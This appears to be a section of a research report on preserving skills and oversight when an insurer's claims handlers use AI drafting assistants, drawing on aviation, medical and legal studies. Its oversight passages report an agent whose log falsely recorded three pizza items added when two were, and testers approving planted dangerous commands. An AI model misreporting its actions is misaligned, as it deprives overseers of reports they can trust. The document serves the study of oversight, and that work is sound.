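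*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best experiment on this. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write all the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

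The widest gap was on debugging, or finding out why code does not work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical participant hit three errors without AI and one with it. This matters for any job that increasingly consists of checking AI output, because checking requires the skill that suffered most.

The Next Web describes the participants as mostly junior, but only four of the 52 had three years of coding experience or less, so the experiment is about learning something new at any stage of a career. It lasted about an hour, with a quiz straight after the tasks, and no participant had the incentive of needing Trio for their job. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less from the user, but they did not test one.

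How people used the assistant seemed to matter a good deal:

| What participants did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix problems repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
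| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have picked the better methods. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, which again suggests that the thinking is what counts.

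There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of learners practise in a different style, consistent with using AI, but could not establish that AI caused the difference. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5%. After the AI was removed, their rate did not differ significantly from the starting rate, so there was no detectable lasting gain or loss in skill. However, these doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they already had the basics.

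An employer cannot detect never-skilling by watching for a decline, because a new handler's results may improve steadily and still level off far below what the job needs, so new staff need a fixed standard to reach. Ong and colleagues might not let trainees use AI until they have basic competence. Shen and Tamkin's results hint at a less strict rule, under which a new handler may ask the assistant what "gradual deterioration" means in a policy but may not ask it to decide the claim or draft the letter.

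Either version would slow work in the short run, because the employer would be withholding AI from less experienced workers. Shen and Tamkin note that in most earlier studies, these workers gained the most productivity from AI.

### Encouragement or quotas

An employer that wants its experienced staff to practise without AI has to choose between encouraging them and requiring a set amount. The FAA and Ong and colleagues disagree on this choice.

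The FAA prefers to encourage pilots to fly manually, including for an occasional departure, arrival or whole flight, which gives them practice at planning as well as steering. It advises against rules such as "shall fly manually at least 10 hours/month" when there is no scientific evidence for the number.

If pilots had to fly a set number of hours by hand each month, one who was two hours short at the end of the month might fly by hand in weather that calls for the autopilot. Ten easy hours in clear skies may also do less good than one difficult arrival.

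Ong and colleagues favour quotas partly because the unaided cases would give hospitals a baseline for measuring their doctors. Merely permitting unaided work may also achieve little. Asiana's pilots were allowed to fly by hand but almost never did.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because binding US rules already require airline pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in training, including a departure, an arrival and the recovery from a stall. The FAA objects to counting hours on ordinary flights, but not to making pilots demonstrate their skills. It warns that the required exercises may be too familiar to reveal a pilot's real skill, and suggests surprising crews with others, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight directors, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

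Could anyone supply the evidence that would justify a number? Leonidov tries, with a standard forgetting curve:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is the starting level of skill, R(t) is the level after time t without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov sets the minimum acceptable level at 80% of the starting level, which a person reaches after ln(1.25)/λ. When practice is due therefore depends almost entirely on λ. If a claims handler loses 10% of a skill in six months, practice is due after nearly 13 months. If the loss is 30% in six months, it is due in under four. Nobody has measured the rate for claims handling, and the formula does not show how much practice it takes to restore lost skill.

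### How people fill a quota

Quotas also change how staff work. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month, with a fine for repeatedly falling short. The study covers required AI use rather than required work without AI, but it shows in unusual detail how people meet a quota.

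In 12% of the months in which an employee used the assistant at all, the employee met the target of 200 queries exactly, and in 95% the total was no more than 220. Queries clustered in the last days of the month. The researchers, who could read every query, found that 31% were repeats or unrelated to work.

The company later halved the target, and its branches made the change at different times, which allowed a fair comparison. Usage fell by 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, and useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales rose by about 7% among sales staff, the only group whose output the researchers could see.

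The mandate did get more employees to try the assistant, so this doesn't settle the argument in the FAA's favour. Fewer than 15% had tried it in the month before the order, and 59% had by the end of June. A quota seems to get people to start doing something but does little to make them do it well.

Workers could also game a requirement to practice without AI. A handler who owes eight unaided letters a month could pick the eight simplest claims and write them on the last afternoon, or use AI anyway. In a pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the next pilot, which had stricter warnings, about a quarter did. These were online workers with no stake in keeping a skill, but claims handlers who are behind on their work might be tempted too.

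### AI-free Fridays

The simplest scheme for an office is a day without AI, such as the AI-free Fridays that Fast Company Middle East dismisses. It applies to everyone equally, and it is easy to announce and enforce because the company can switch the assistant off.

Its weakness is that most office work can wait. A handler who can put aside a confusing draft until the afternoon can also put aside a difficult claim until Monday. Friday would gradually fill with easy files and meetings, and people would mainly practice the work they were least likely to forget.

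The Polish clinics had something close to AI-free days. After the AI was introduced, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, depending on the date. If AI caused the fall in detection, working without it almost half the time did not prevent the fall. Those days were not designed as practice, and detection might have fallen further without them. Still, employers have little evidence that one AI-free day in five would be enough to maintain skills.

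Having a colleague review the decision might make the difference. If the problem is partly attention, as the comparison with Norway suggests, a handler who expects a review has a reason to read the whole file. This is a guess, but it is easy to try.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Every pilot has to be able to fly the aircraft by hand at any time, even for an entire flight, because nobody else can come aboard to do it. Few office skills have to be ready at all times, because a team can wait for an expert, hire one or relearn the skill. Where AI does a small task better than people, the team may not need the skill.

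A reasonable test is whether losing the skill would lead to wrong decisions before anyone could relearn it or bring in someone who has it. Skills needed to check the AI usually meet this test, because the team uses them every day and might not notice losing them. Skills that matter only when the system is down usually don't meet it, or only one or two people need to keep them.

| Skill | What happens if the team loses it | Who should keep it |
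|---|---|---|
| Working out from the file what caused the damage | Handlers approve wrong drafts, and may not find out for months | Every handler |
| Judging whether an exclusion applies | The same, and policyholders bear much of the loss | Every handler |
| Sensing that a repair cost is too high | Overpayments that nobody complains about | Every handler |
| Writing a clear letter from scratch | Letters are slower and clumsier during an outage | Two or three people |
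| Finding a clause in a long policy without a search tool | Work slows down during an outage | Nobody in particular |
| Adding up a settlement by hand | Very little, since a spreadsheet will do it | Nobody |

Under this test, the team needs to practise only the judgement that goes into a decision, not its whole job as it was before the assistant. The step-down clause already provides some of that practice, because handlers note the decision they expect before opening a draft. But it is weaker practice than deciding the claim alone, because a handler who knows that a draft is coming may skim the file, as the mammogram experiment suggests.

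### What it would cost the claims team

Suppose each of the ten handlers decides two claims a week without the assistant. If each claim takes an extra 20 minutes, this adds 6 hours and 40 minutes to the team's work. If a colleague also spends ten minutes scoring each one, the total rises to ten hours a week, or one hour per handler. An AI-free Friday covering a fifth of the 500 weekly claims would add more than 33 hours, even without scoring.

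If an hour costs the insurer £30, the smaller scheme costs about £15,600 a year. It would pay for itself by preventing 16 wrong decisions that cost £1,000 each, out of about 26,000 claims. That seems a small number, but nobody knows whether the scheme would prevent that many.

The figure of two unaided claims per person each week is based on what the team needs to measure, not on knowledge of how much practice maintains a skill. Twenty unaided claims a week make 520 in six months, enough for an 80% chance of noticing if the team's error rate without AI rose from 10% to 16% between one half-year and the next. Each person would do only 52 in that time, which is far too few to judge individuals. Budzyń and colleagues had the same difficulty with individual doctors.

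The clause could read:

> Each week the claims system randomly picks two claims above £200 for each handler and switches off the assistant for them. The handler decides each claim from the file and writes down the reasons. A handler who is too busy may put a claim off for up to a week but may not swap it. Before the letter goes out, a colleague who has seen no AI draft checks the decision and the reasons, and the two discuss any mistake. The team leader sees results for the team as a whole, and nobody uses them to set pay or discipline anyone. New handlers work without drafts until they have decided at least 45 out of 50 closed claims correctly. They may ask the assistant to explain a term or a rule, but not to recommend a decision. Handlers who have been away for more than three months decide ten closed claims before they use drafts again. The team reviews these numbers every six months.

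This is a quota, but it is designed to meet the FAA's objections. Handlers cannot fill it with easy claims, because they do not choose the claims. They can avoid practising on a bad day, and they practise the whole decision. Switching off the assistant for those claims makes cheating less convenient, although it won't stop someone from using a chatbot on their phone. The rule about pay and discipline exists because fear of criticism may have kept Asiana's pilots from flying by hand. The rule on absences also follows the FAA, which wants airlines to say how pilots regain their skills after time away.

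The pass mark for new handlers separates accurate handlers from less accurate ones fairly well. Someone who gets 95% of such claims right would pass about 96% of the time, while someone who gets 80% right would pass about 5% of the time. The insurer should use different closed claims for each attempt. Otherwise it will be testing memory, which is also the FAA's concern about familiar flying exercises.

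Vaishya and Vaish want surgeons to stay competent without AI and to be assessed on this periodically. The team could start with only the assessment. If handlers' unaided decisions don't get worse over a year, it could reduce the practice to one claim a week, which would halve the time spent.

### A trial that could settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each person works both with and without AI in a random order. Such trials would help show whether AI lowers skill. They are less suitable for testing whether practice without AI keeps skills, because skill gained or lost in one period may carry over into the next.

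As it introduces an AI assistant, a large insurer could test whether practice without AI preserves skills. It would randomly choose some teams to get the assistant a year later than the others. It would randomly assign the teams that get it straight away to handle zero, two or five claims a week without AI. Every handler would decide 50 closed claims without AI at the start and another 50 after a year.

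Comparing the waiting teams with those that had the assistant and no practice would show whether skill falls. Comparing teams that had different amounts of practice would show whether it helps and how much is enough, which is the evidence the FAA asks for before anyone sets a quota. If handlers' scores typically vary by about 10 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 65 people in each group. Assigning whole teams would raise that to about 90 per group, or nearly forty teams of ten across all groups, because colleagues in the same team tend to resemble one another. Few employers are that large, but several insurers could run the trial together.

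The insurers should also count the wrong letters each group sends in its ordinary work with the assistant. If the teams that practised do better on the closed claims but send just as many wrong letters, practice has preserved a skill that makes no difference to everyday work, and the insurers could have a few people keep it up instead of everyone.

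## Whether people can monitor AI output reliably

A claims handler who could decide a claim well alone may still send a letter with an easily missed mistake if an AI assistant drafted it. Airlines treat noticing mistakes as a separate task, and US regulations require them to write monitoring procedures and train crews in monitoring.

### How a cockpit crew monitors

Under the FAA's guidance, one pilot flies and the other monitors whenever the aircraft is moving, even on the way to the runway. To swap roles, the pilot giving up control says "You have the flight controls", the other replies "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats the original phrase and looks to confirm the exchange. This procedure is meant to prevent a problem seen in some accidents and incidents, where both pilots ended up flying and neither was monitoring. That can happen when the monitoring pilot takes over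 suddenly, because the other pilot is busy wondering why and does not think to start monitoring.

If the aircraft leaves the path the monitoring pilot expects, the monitoring pilot speaks up, then suggests a correction, then takes over if necessary. For example, if the aircraft is slightly above its path to the runway, the monitoring pilot calls "one dot high", referring to the marks on a display, and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and does so. Under a two-challenge rule, if the pilot flying does not respond to two calls in a row, the monitoring pilot announces "I have control, going around" and abandons the landing. A junior pilot therefore does not have to decide in the moment whether it is acceptable to overrule a captain.

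Other duties can interfere with monitoring. One airline had its crews make an announcement to passengers when passing 10,000 feet, which distracted one pilot just when new altitude instructions and radio frequencies were likely. The airline dropped the announcement after reviewing its procedures.

### Reasonableness checks

Crews also check what goes into the flight computer and what comes out. A reasonableness check has to be quick and catch large errors reliably, so pilots need rough figures to compare against. Many pilots, for example, allow about three nautical miles for each 1,000 feet of descent. By that rule, a 30,000-foot descent should start about 90 miles out, and a computed figure of 40 miles would suggest an entry error. If the crew are still at the gate, they can check other sources to find the mistake. If they are about to descend, the FAA suggests switching to a simpler, more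 conservative option.

Airline crews miss many errors even though they are trained and have procedures for catching them. The FAA quotes a 2015 report from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, in which pilots failed to notice 44% of a sample of errors in entering data or using the automated systems. The FAA does not describe the sample, which may leave out mistakes that pilots corrected at once, so 44% may overstate how often pilots miss such errors.

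The insurer could work out rough ranges from its closed claims, such as the middle 90% of settlements for a burst pipe. A handler would recheck any draft outside the range. One in ten correct settlements would also fall outside it, so the check would take some time. It would not catch a wrongly refused claim, because a refusal has no amount to check.

### One handler and a draft

A handler reviewing drafts alone has no equivalent of the monitoring pilot. The handler is responsible for the decision, reads the evidence and checks the software, and nobody points out when their attention drifts. Asking the assistant to check its own letter is a poor substitute for a second person, because it may misread the plumber's report the same way twice.

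Some mistakes also can't be seen in the draft. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing fact. A lawyer can check a citation against the record, but can find an omission only by redoing the tool's work. Reading a refusal letter carefully will not show a handler that the assistant left out the plumber's report.

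### How many planted errors people catch

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the raters that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but did not mention the planted errors. The raters caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to about 10% of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often. The AI's help made the raters more accurate on the scores the researchers had not changed, so an assistant can be useful even to people who miss many of its errors.

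Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks with a coding agent. In two of them the agent's code was wrong but passed the checks that came with the task. Participants found and fixed 28% of these silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. The feedback may have helped, but everyone received it, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

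Participants usually didn't realize when they had missed something. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they did not. They also spent more of their time not typing when they resolved the defect, which may mean they were reading and thinking. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An employer should probably choose reviewers who know the work, and should not rely much on a checkbox that says "I have checked this".

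Wrong suggestions can mislead doctors too. Sánchez describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound ones, so the course did not fully protect them.

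Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, does not appear in every study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts doing realistic work. Claims handlers are experts doing their own job, so they may well do better than the online workers. But the radiologists were also experts, so an employer has no good reason to assume that its staff catch nearly everything.

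### Approving an agent's actions

Some agents ask permission before each step, so the user has to make many small decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, which could be sensible because most are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at one large decision than at many small ones.

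Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The company published these results to justify making the automated check its default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and an engineer working on a live database would presumably be more careful. The decline within sessions is more worrying, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones clicking fastest. Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the blocked share only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just six commands that the check had let through.

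Better displays may not make monitoring reliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a redesigned record of an agent's work. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier test, an agent ordering pizza logged three items as added to the cart when it had added only two, and the participant believed the log. The leader of a claims team whose agent makes payments should therefore check them against the bank's records as well as the agent's own.

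### A second model as the checker

If an automated check does so well, the insurer might have another AI model review the drafts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93 because they tended to miss different ones. The seven that they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would matter a great deal to a handler who had to investigate each one.

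*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help changes what people do. Seventy-two doctors worked through six cases with ChatGPT available. In three of the cases, its recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which of the two signals helped.

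The claims team could have a second model from a different supplier check the letter for facts and clauses that do not match the file, while the handler concentrates on what the letter leaves out. Approval from the second model might encourage handlers to skip the file, so the team would need to measure the effect.

### Why reliable systems get less attention

Wiener doubted in 1985 that pilots could effectively monitor equipment that rarely failed. Part of the reason is that checking less can be a sensible response to a better machine. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours, the ideal worker lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI gets 2% or 20% wrong. A better AI saves checking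 time, but the finished work does not improve until the AI's error rate falls below that level.

In the model, a worker who trusts the AI too much checks too little. A handler who believes that 0.2% of drafts are wrong, when the true figure is 2%, would rationally stop checking. Lijo tried something similar with an AI reviewer in place of a person. When told that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it actually did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

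Ordinary experience encourages this overconfidence. A handler who reads 50 drafts a week, 2% of them wrong, will receive no wrong drafts in 36% of weeks. A week in which the handler misses an error feels the same as a week without one, because feedback in office work is slow or absent.

A visible failure makes people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These samples are small, but a team that sees one bad AI-written letter will probably not stay alert for months.

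### Planting errors on purpose

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing people's attention directly. They define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly puts a mistake into the AI's output, either by editing it or by instructing the model to mislead. A user who rejects the advice passes, and one who accepts it may be over-reliant. To confirm over-reliance, the investigator also needs to know that the user would have got the problem right unaided. The claims team's weekly unaided decisions would help establish this, at least for the team as a whole.

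The closest precedent for drills that plant errors is the fake scam email that many companies send to see whether staff click on it. A planted error in a claims decision could do more harm, so the drill needs a safeguard. In Hunter and colleagues' example, doctors review AI-drafted emails to patients, and the system blocks any email with a planted error even if the doctor presses send. Doctors can suspend drills when something is urgent. After a drill, investigators tell participants about the planted error and check for harm. Where even a brief error would be too dangerous, as in nuclear command, the drill should run in a separate training environment.

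Staff may resent being tricked in drills. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills could make people anxious, or lead them to reject good advice or use AI tools the employer does not monitor. They recommend debriefs and a mild first response, such as a warning. The claims team would do better still to keep individual results out of pay and discipline, as it does for unaided practice.

Cost is a smaller problem. A planted error has to matter but be plausible enough to miss, and someone has to establish the right answer first. If preparing each error takes the team leader half an hour at £30 an hour, four a week would cost about £3,100 a year.

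Staff who expect drills may also read more carefully, which would help policyholders but inflate the measured catch rate. They might learn to recognise the drills, so the team leader should copy mistakes that the assistant has really made. However, expecting a test does not guarantee vigilance. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and most still approved the dangerous command.

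That experiment and the studies of teachers and doctors used the main elements of a drill, but all took place in test settings. It is much less clear whether any employer has run reliance drills in ordinary work, and with what results. Hunter and colleagues offered no trial results of their own.

### What a 60% catch rate means for 500 drafts

Suppose the assistant drafts 500 letters a week, 2% are wrong, and handlers catch 60% of the wrong ones. Each week they correct six of the ten wrong letters and send the other four, which adds up to about 208 wrong letters a year.

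A more accurate assistant might barely reduce the number of wrong letters sent. If it made half as many errors but handlers checked less carefully and caught only 30% of them, 3.5 wrong letters would go out each week instead of 4. Having a second person review every draft would help more. If two reviewers each caught 60% of errors independently, 1.6 wrong letters would go out each week. But people tend to miss the same well-hidden mistakes, and if the second reviewer caught only 30% of what the first had missed, 2.8 would go out.

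The insurer does not know that its handlers catch 60%. Its weekly check of 20 random drafts would turn up about 21 wrong ones in a year, enough to place the catch rate somewhere between 40% and 80%. Planted errors give a sharper answer sooner. For a catch rate p and n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives these figures when p is 60%:

| Margin of error | Planted errors needed | Time at four a week |
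|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 23 | 6 weeks |
| ±15 points | 41 | 10 weeks |
| ±10 points | 92 | 23 weeks |
| ±5 points | 369 | 92 weeks |

Ten points is precise enough to tell a team that catches 60% of errors from one that catches 40%, and the insurer would reach that precision in under six months. In their medical example, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting one error in every thousand emails. At that rate the claims team would need three and a half years.

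### A monitoring clause

The clause should say what to compare the letter with, since reading the letter alone cannot reveal an omission. It should also make corrections easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If changing a decision requires a form that approving it does not, people will approve some wrong drafts for that reason alone.

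> Before opening a draft, the handler named on the claim reads the file and notes the expected decision and the facts it depends on. The handler then checks each fact in the draft against the file, looks for any noted fact the draft leaves out, and compares the amount with the team's list of usual costs. Correcting a draft takes no more steps than approving it. Nobody reviews more than 15 drafts a day, or more than five without a break or other work. Before any refusal above £1,000 goes out, a second handler decides the claim from the file without seeing the draft. If the two disagree and the first handler leaves two queries unanswered, the second takes over the claim and records the change. Each week the team leader checks ten of the agent's payments against the claim files and the bank's records. The leader also plants errors in four drafts. Handlers know that this happens but not when,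 and the system holds those letters until the handler has seen the correct answer. The leader reports results for the whole team, and nobody uses them for pay or discipline.

The limit of 15 drafts a day is a guess. At ten minutes per draft, it allows two and a half hours of reviewing a day, and the team could still handle 500 drafts a week with three people away. If 25 claims a week need a second decision at 20 minutes each, that adds just over eight hours a week. The team should exclude planted errors from its weekly sample of 20, or it might turn off drafting because of errors its leader planted.

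The second handler sees only the claims where a mistake would cost a policyholder the most. Requiring senior approval for everything, as Amazon reportedly did for AI-assisted changes, would give one person a long queue of mostly correct work, and Anthropic's testers did worst under those conditions.

### Testing whether the duty works

Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with at least 150 medical students, who would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. The trial would show whether a drill improves judgement within the hour, but an employer needs to know whether the effect lasts for months.

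A large insurer could randomly assign the clause to some teams and not others. It would plant the same errors in both groups' work but give feedback only to the teams under the clause. If the clause raised the catch rate from 60% to 75%, the insurer would need somewhat more than 150 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The insurer should also count the correct drafts that handlers reject, since a team that rejected every draft would catch every error.

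Planted errors only approximate real ones, so auditors should check letters that have already been sent, without knowing which group each letter came from. Detecting a drop in the share of wrong letters from 0.8% to 0.4% would take about 5,800 audits per group, or nearly 2,000 hours for both groups at ten minutes per audit. If mistakes are concentrated in refusal letters, auditing only those would require far fewer audits.

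A third group could use a second AI model and skip the clause's extra human checks. If that group's letters were just as accurate, the insurer could keep the second model, continue auditing a sample, and free up the handlers' time.

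## Whether employers can sustain such rules without an aviation-style regulator

The claims team now has draft rules on stepping down, practising without AI and monitoring, but nobody outside the team would notice if it stopped following them. Airlines cannot drop their rules so easily, because the law requires some of them and managers can see from safety data when others are failing.

### What the law requires of airlines

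US federal regulations (eCFR) list what airline pilots must fly by hand in an approved simulator, including slow flight, flight without reliable speed readings, and an instrument departure and arrival. Pilots must repeat most of this training every 24 months (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). Captains also need a line check, in which an examiner watches them fly an ordinary route, and, every six months, either a proficiency check or simulator training.

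Pilots who miss their recurrent training or proficiency check become "unqualified" under the eCFR and need further training to requalify. An airline that put off training to get through a busy season would soon run short of pilots it could legally use.

Under a separate rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Pilot monitoring*, any pilot who is at the controls but not flying must monitor in the way the airline's manual sets out. The regulator leaves much of the detail to the airline but obliges pilots to follow the manual. An employer cannot give its manual the force of law, though it can put the rules into employment contracts.

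Much of what employers might copy is only advice, even for airlines. For example, the FAA's circular recommends hand-flying on ordinary flights. Asiana's pilots rarely did it, and the FAA could not easily tell how often U.S. pilots did. Regulators can be sure only of the practice pilots get in simulators.

Binding rules also take years to take effect. The simulator requirements followed a crash near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, in which 50 people died after the captain reacted wrongly to a stall warning. The FAA issued the rule in 2013 and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply. If a rule about AI assistants took ten years, employers would have replaced the software that prompted it long before the rule took effect.

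### How an airline finds out that a rule is failing

The FAA wants airlines to review their flight path procedures regularly and to check that they work in practice, using several sources of safety data. Accident investigators provide another source. The claims team has equivalents for only some of these sources.

| Source | How it works in aviation | What the claims team has |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data monitoring | The airline searches recordings of ordinary flights for problems such as unstable approaches | Logs of drafts, corrections and payments |
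| Confidential reports | Pilots describe mistakes and near misses, with some protection from punishment | Nothing yet |
| Observed flights | Trained observers ride in the cockpit and note errors without grading the crew | The weekly check of 20 drafts |
| Independent investigation | A body outside the airline works out why an accident happened | Nothing yet |

Airlines need several sources of safety information because each leaves something out. A recording can show that an aircraft came in too fast, but the pilot may be the only person who knows why. To encourage pilots to explain, NASA runs the national reporting system and removes names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. The NTSB investigates accidents independently of the FAA, but it can only recommend changes, as it did after the Asiana crash.

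A review can find badly timed tasks, as it did at the airline that dropped its passenger announcement at 10,000 feet. The announcement was harmless in itself, and a manager who did not consider the crew's other tasks at that height would probably have kept it.

The FAA gives another example, closer to the claims team's situation. Some airlines had crews call out every change of automation mode. This worked well until crews got busy, when they sometimes stopped making the calls. Some airlines now ask for a callout only when a change is unexpected or comes at a critical point in the flight. The claims team's rule that handlers note their expected decision before opening each draft could fail in the same way. If it did, requiring the note only for refusals and large claims would be better than keeping a rule that people ignore when busy.

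### What binds employers in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on workplace AI, places duties on organisations that use AI systems ("deployers") as well as on suppliers. In July 2026, lawmakers weakened one of the two duties most relevant here and postponed the other.

Employers in the European Union used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has required them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. This weakened duty applies to every employer in the EU whose staff use AI, however low the risk. An employer could probably meet it with a short course and no test, whereas a pilot has to pass a check.

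The postponed duty concerns human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, stop using the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities. They will also have to tell workers before using such a system on them.

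These duties are the closest in the Act to an airline's, but they don't set how often overseers should practise or how many errors they should catch. They were due to start in August 2026, but for most workplace uses they now start on 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so whether it stays exempt may depend on whether a new AI model counts as such a change.

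Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the July changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If enough lawmakers agree, they could reduce the duties again before they apply.

### Which workplaces the oversight duty reaches

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting job applications, managing workers, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan among high-risk uses. In insurance, the high-risk category covers assessing risk and setting prices for life and health policies. The Commission's *Essential Services* examples place health insurance claims management outside the category, and a claim for a burst pipe is even more clearly outside it.

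The same examples include a chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about whether a particular person qualifies for public care benefits. That chatbot counts as high-risk even though the official makes the decision. The oversight duty would not apply if a claims handler asked a nearly identical assistant whether an exclusion applies to a flooded house.

DLA Piper (2026) explains that an employer's purpose in using a general-purpose assistant also decides whether the tool is high-risk, and that the employer may even take on the supplier's obligations. If the team leader asked a chatbot to rank handlers by the errors they missed, the insurer might be running a high-risk system for managing workers.

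An employer should write down why it thinks each use is or isn't high-risk, and check again before December 2027. The Commission published draft guidelines on this question in May 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* treats routing insurance claims as needing a proper analysis. It also reports that companies asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisation chart, which only names the person responsible.

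An insurer that operates only in Britain is outside the Act unless people in the EU use its AI's output, but its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, still requires it to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. This task-first rule applies whatever software the handler used. A policyholder who disagrees with the insurer's decision can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

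### The lawyers' version

Lawyers have a similar duty. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge accepted that lawyers may use AI, but faulted these lawyers for failing to check its output and for standing by the cases after others questioned them. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task.

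This duty is better enforced than most because opposing lawyers have an incentive to look up the citations, yet courts still find invented cases. A policyholder whose claim is wrongly refused has no lawyer checking the decision and may not know what to look up, so a duty on claims handlers alone would probably achieve less.

None of these rules requires an employer to have staff practise without AI, to set a trigger for stepping down, to measure how many AI errors people catch, or to report an ordinary AI mistake to anyone who could learn from it. The claims team depends on its own managers for all of that.

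### When managers reward AI use

Managers may have reasons to want employees to use AI more. Some companies have set targets for using it, and the medical-device company that demanded 200 queries a month got many that were repeated or irrelevant. At Amazon, employees reportedly ran AI agents on pointless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard. It ranked them by how many tokens they used, which are the small chunks of text that AI models process and suppliers charge for. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company scrapped the leaderboard in May 2026.

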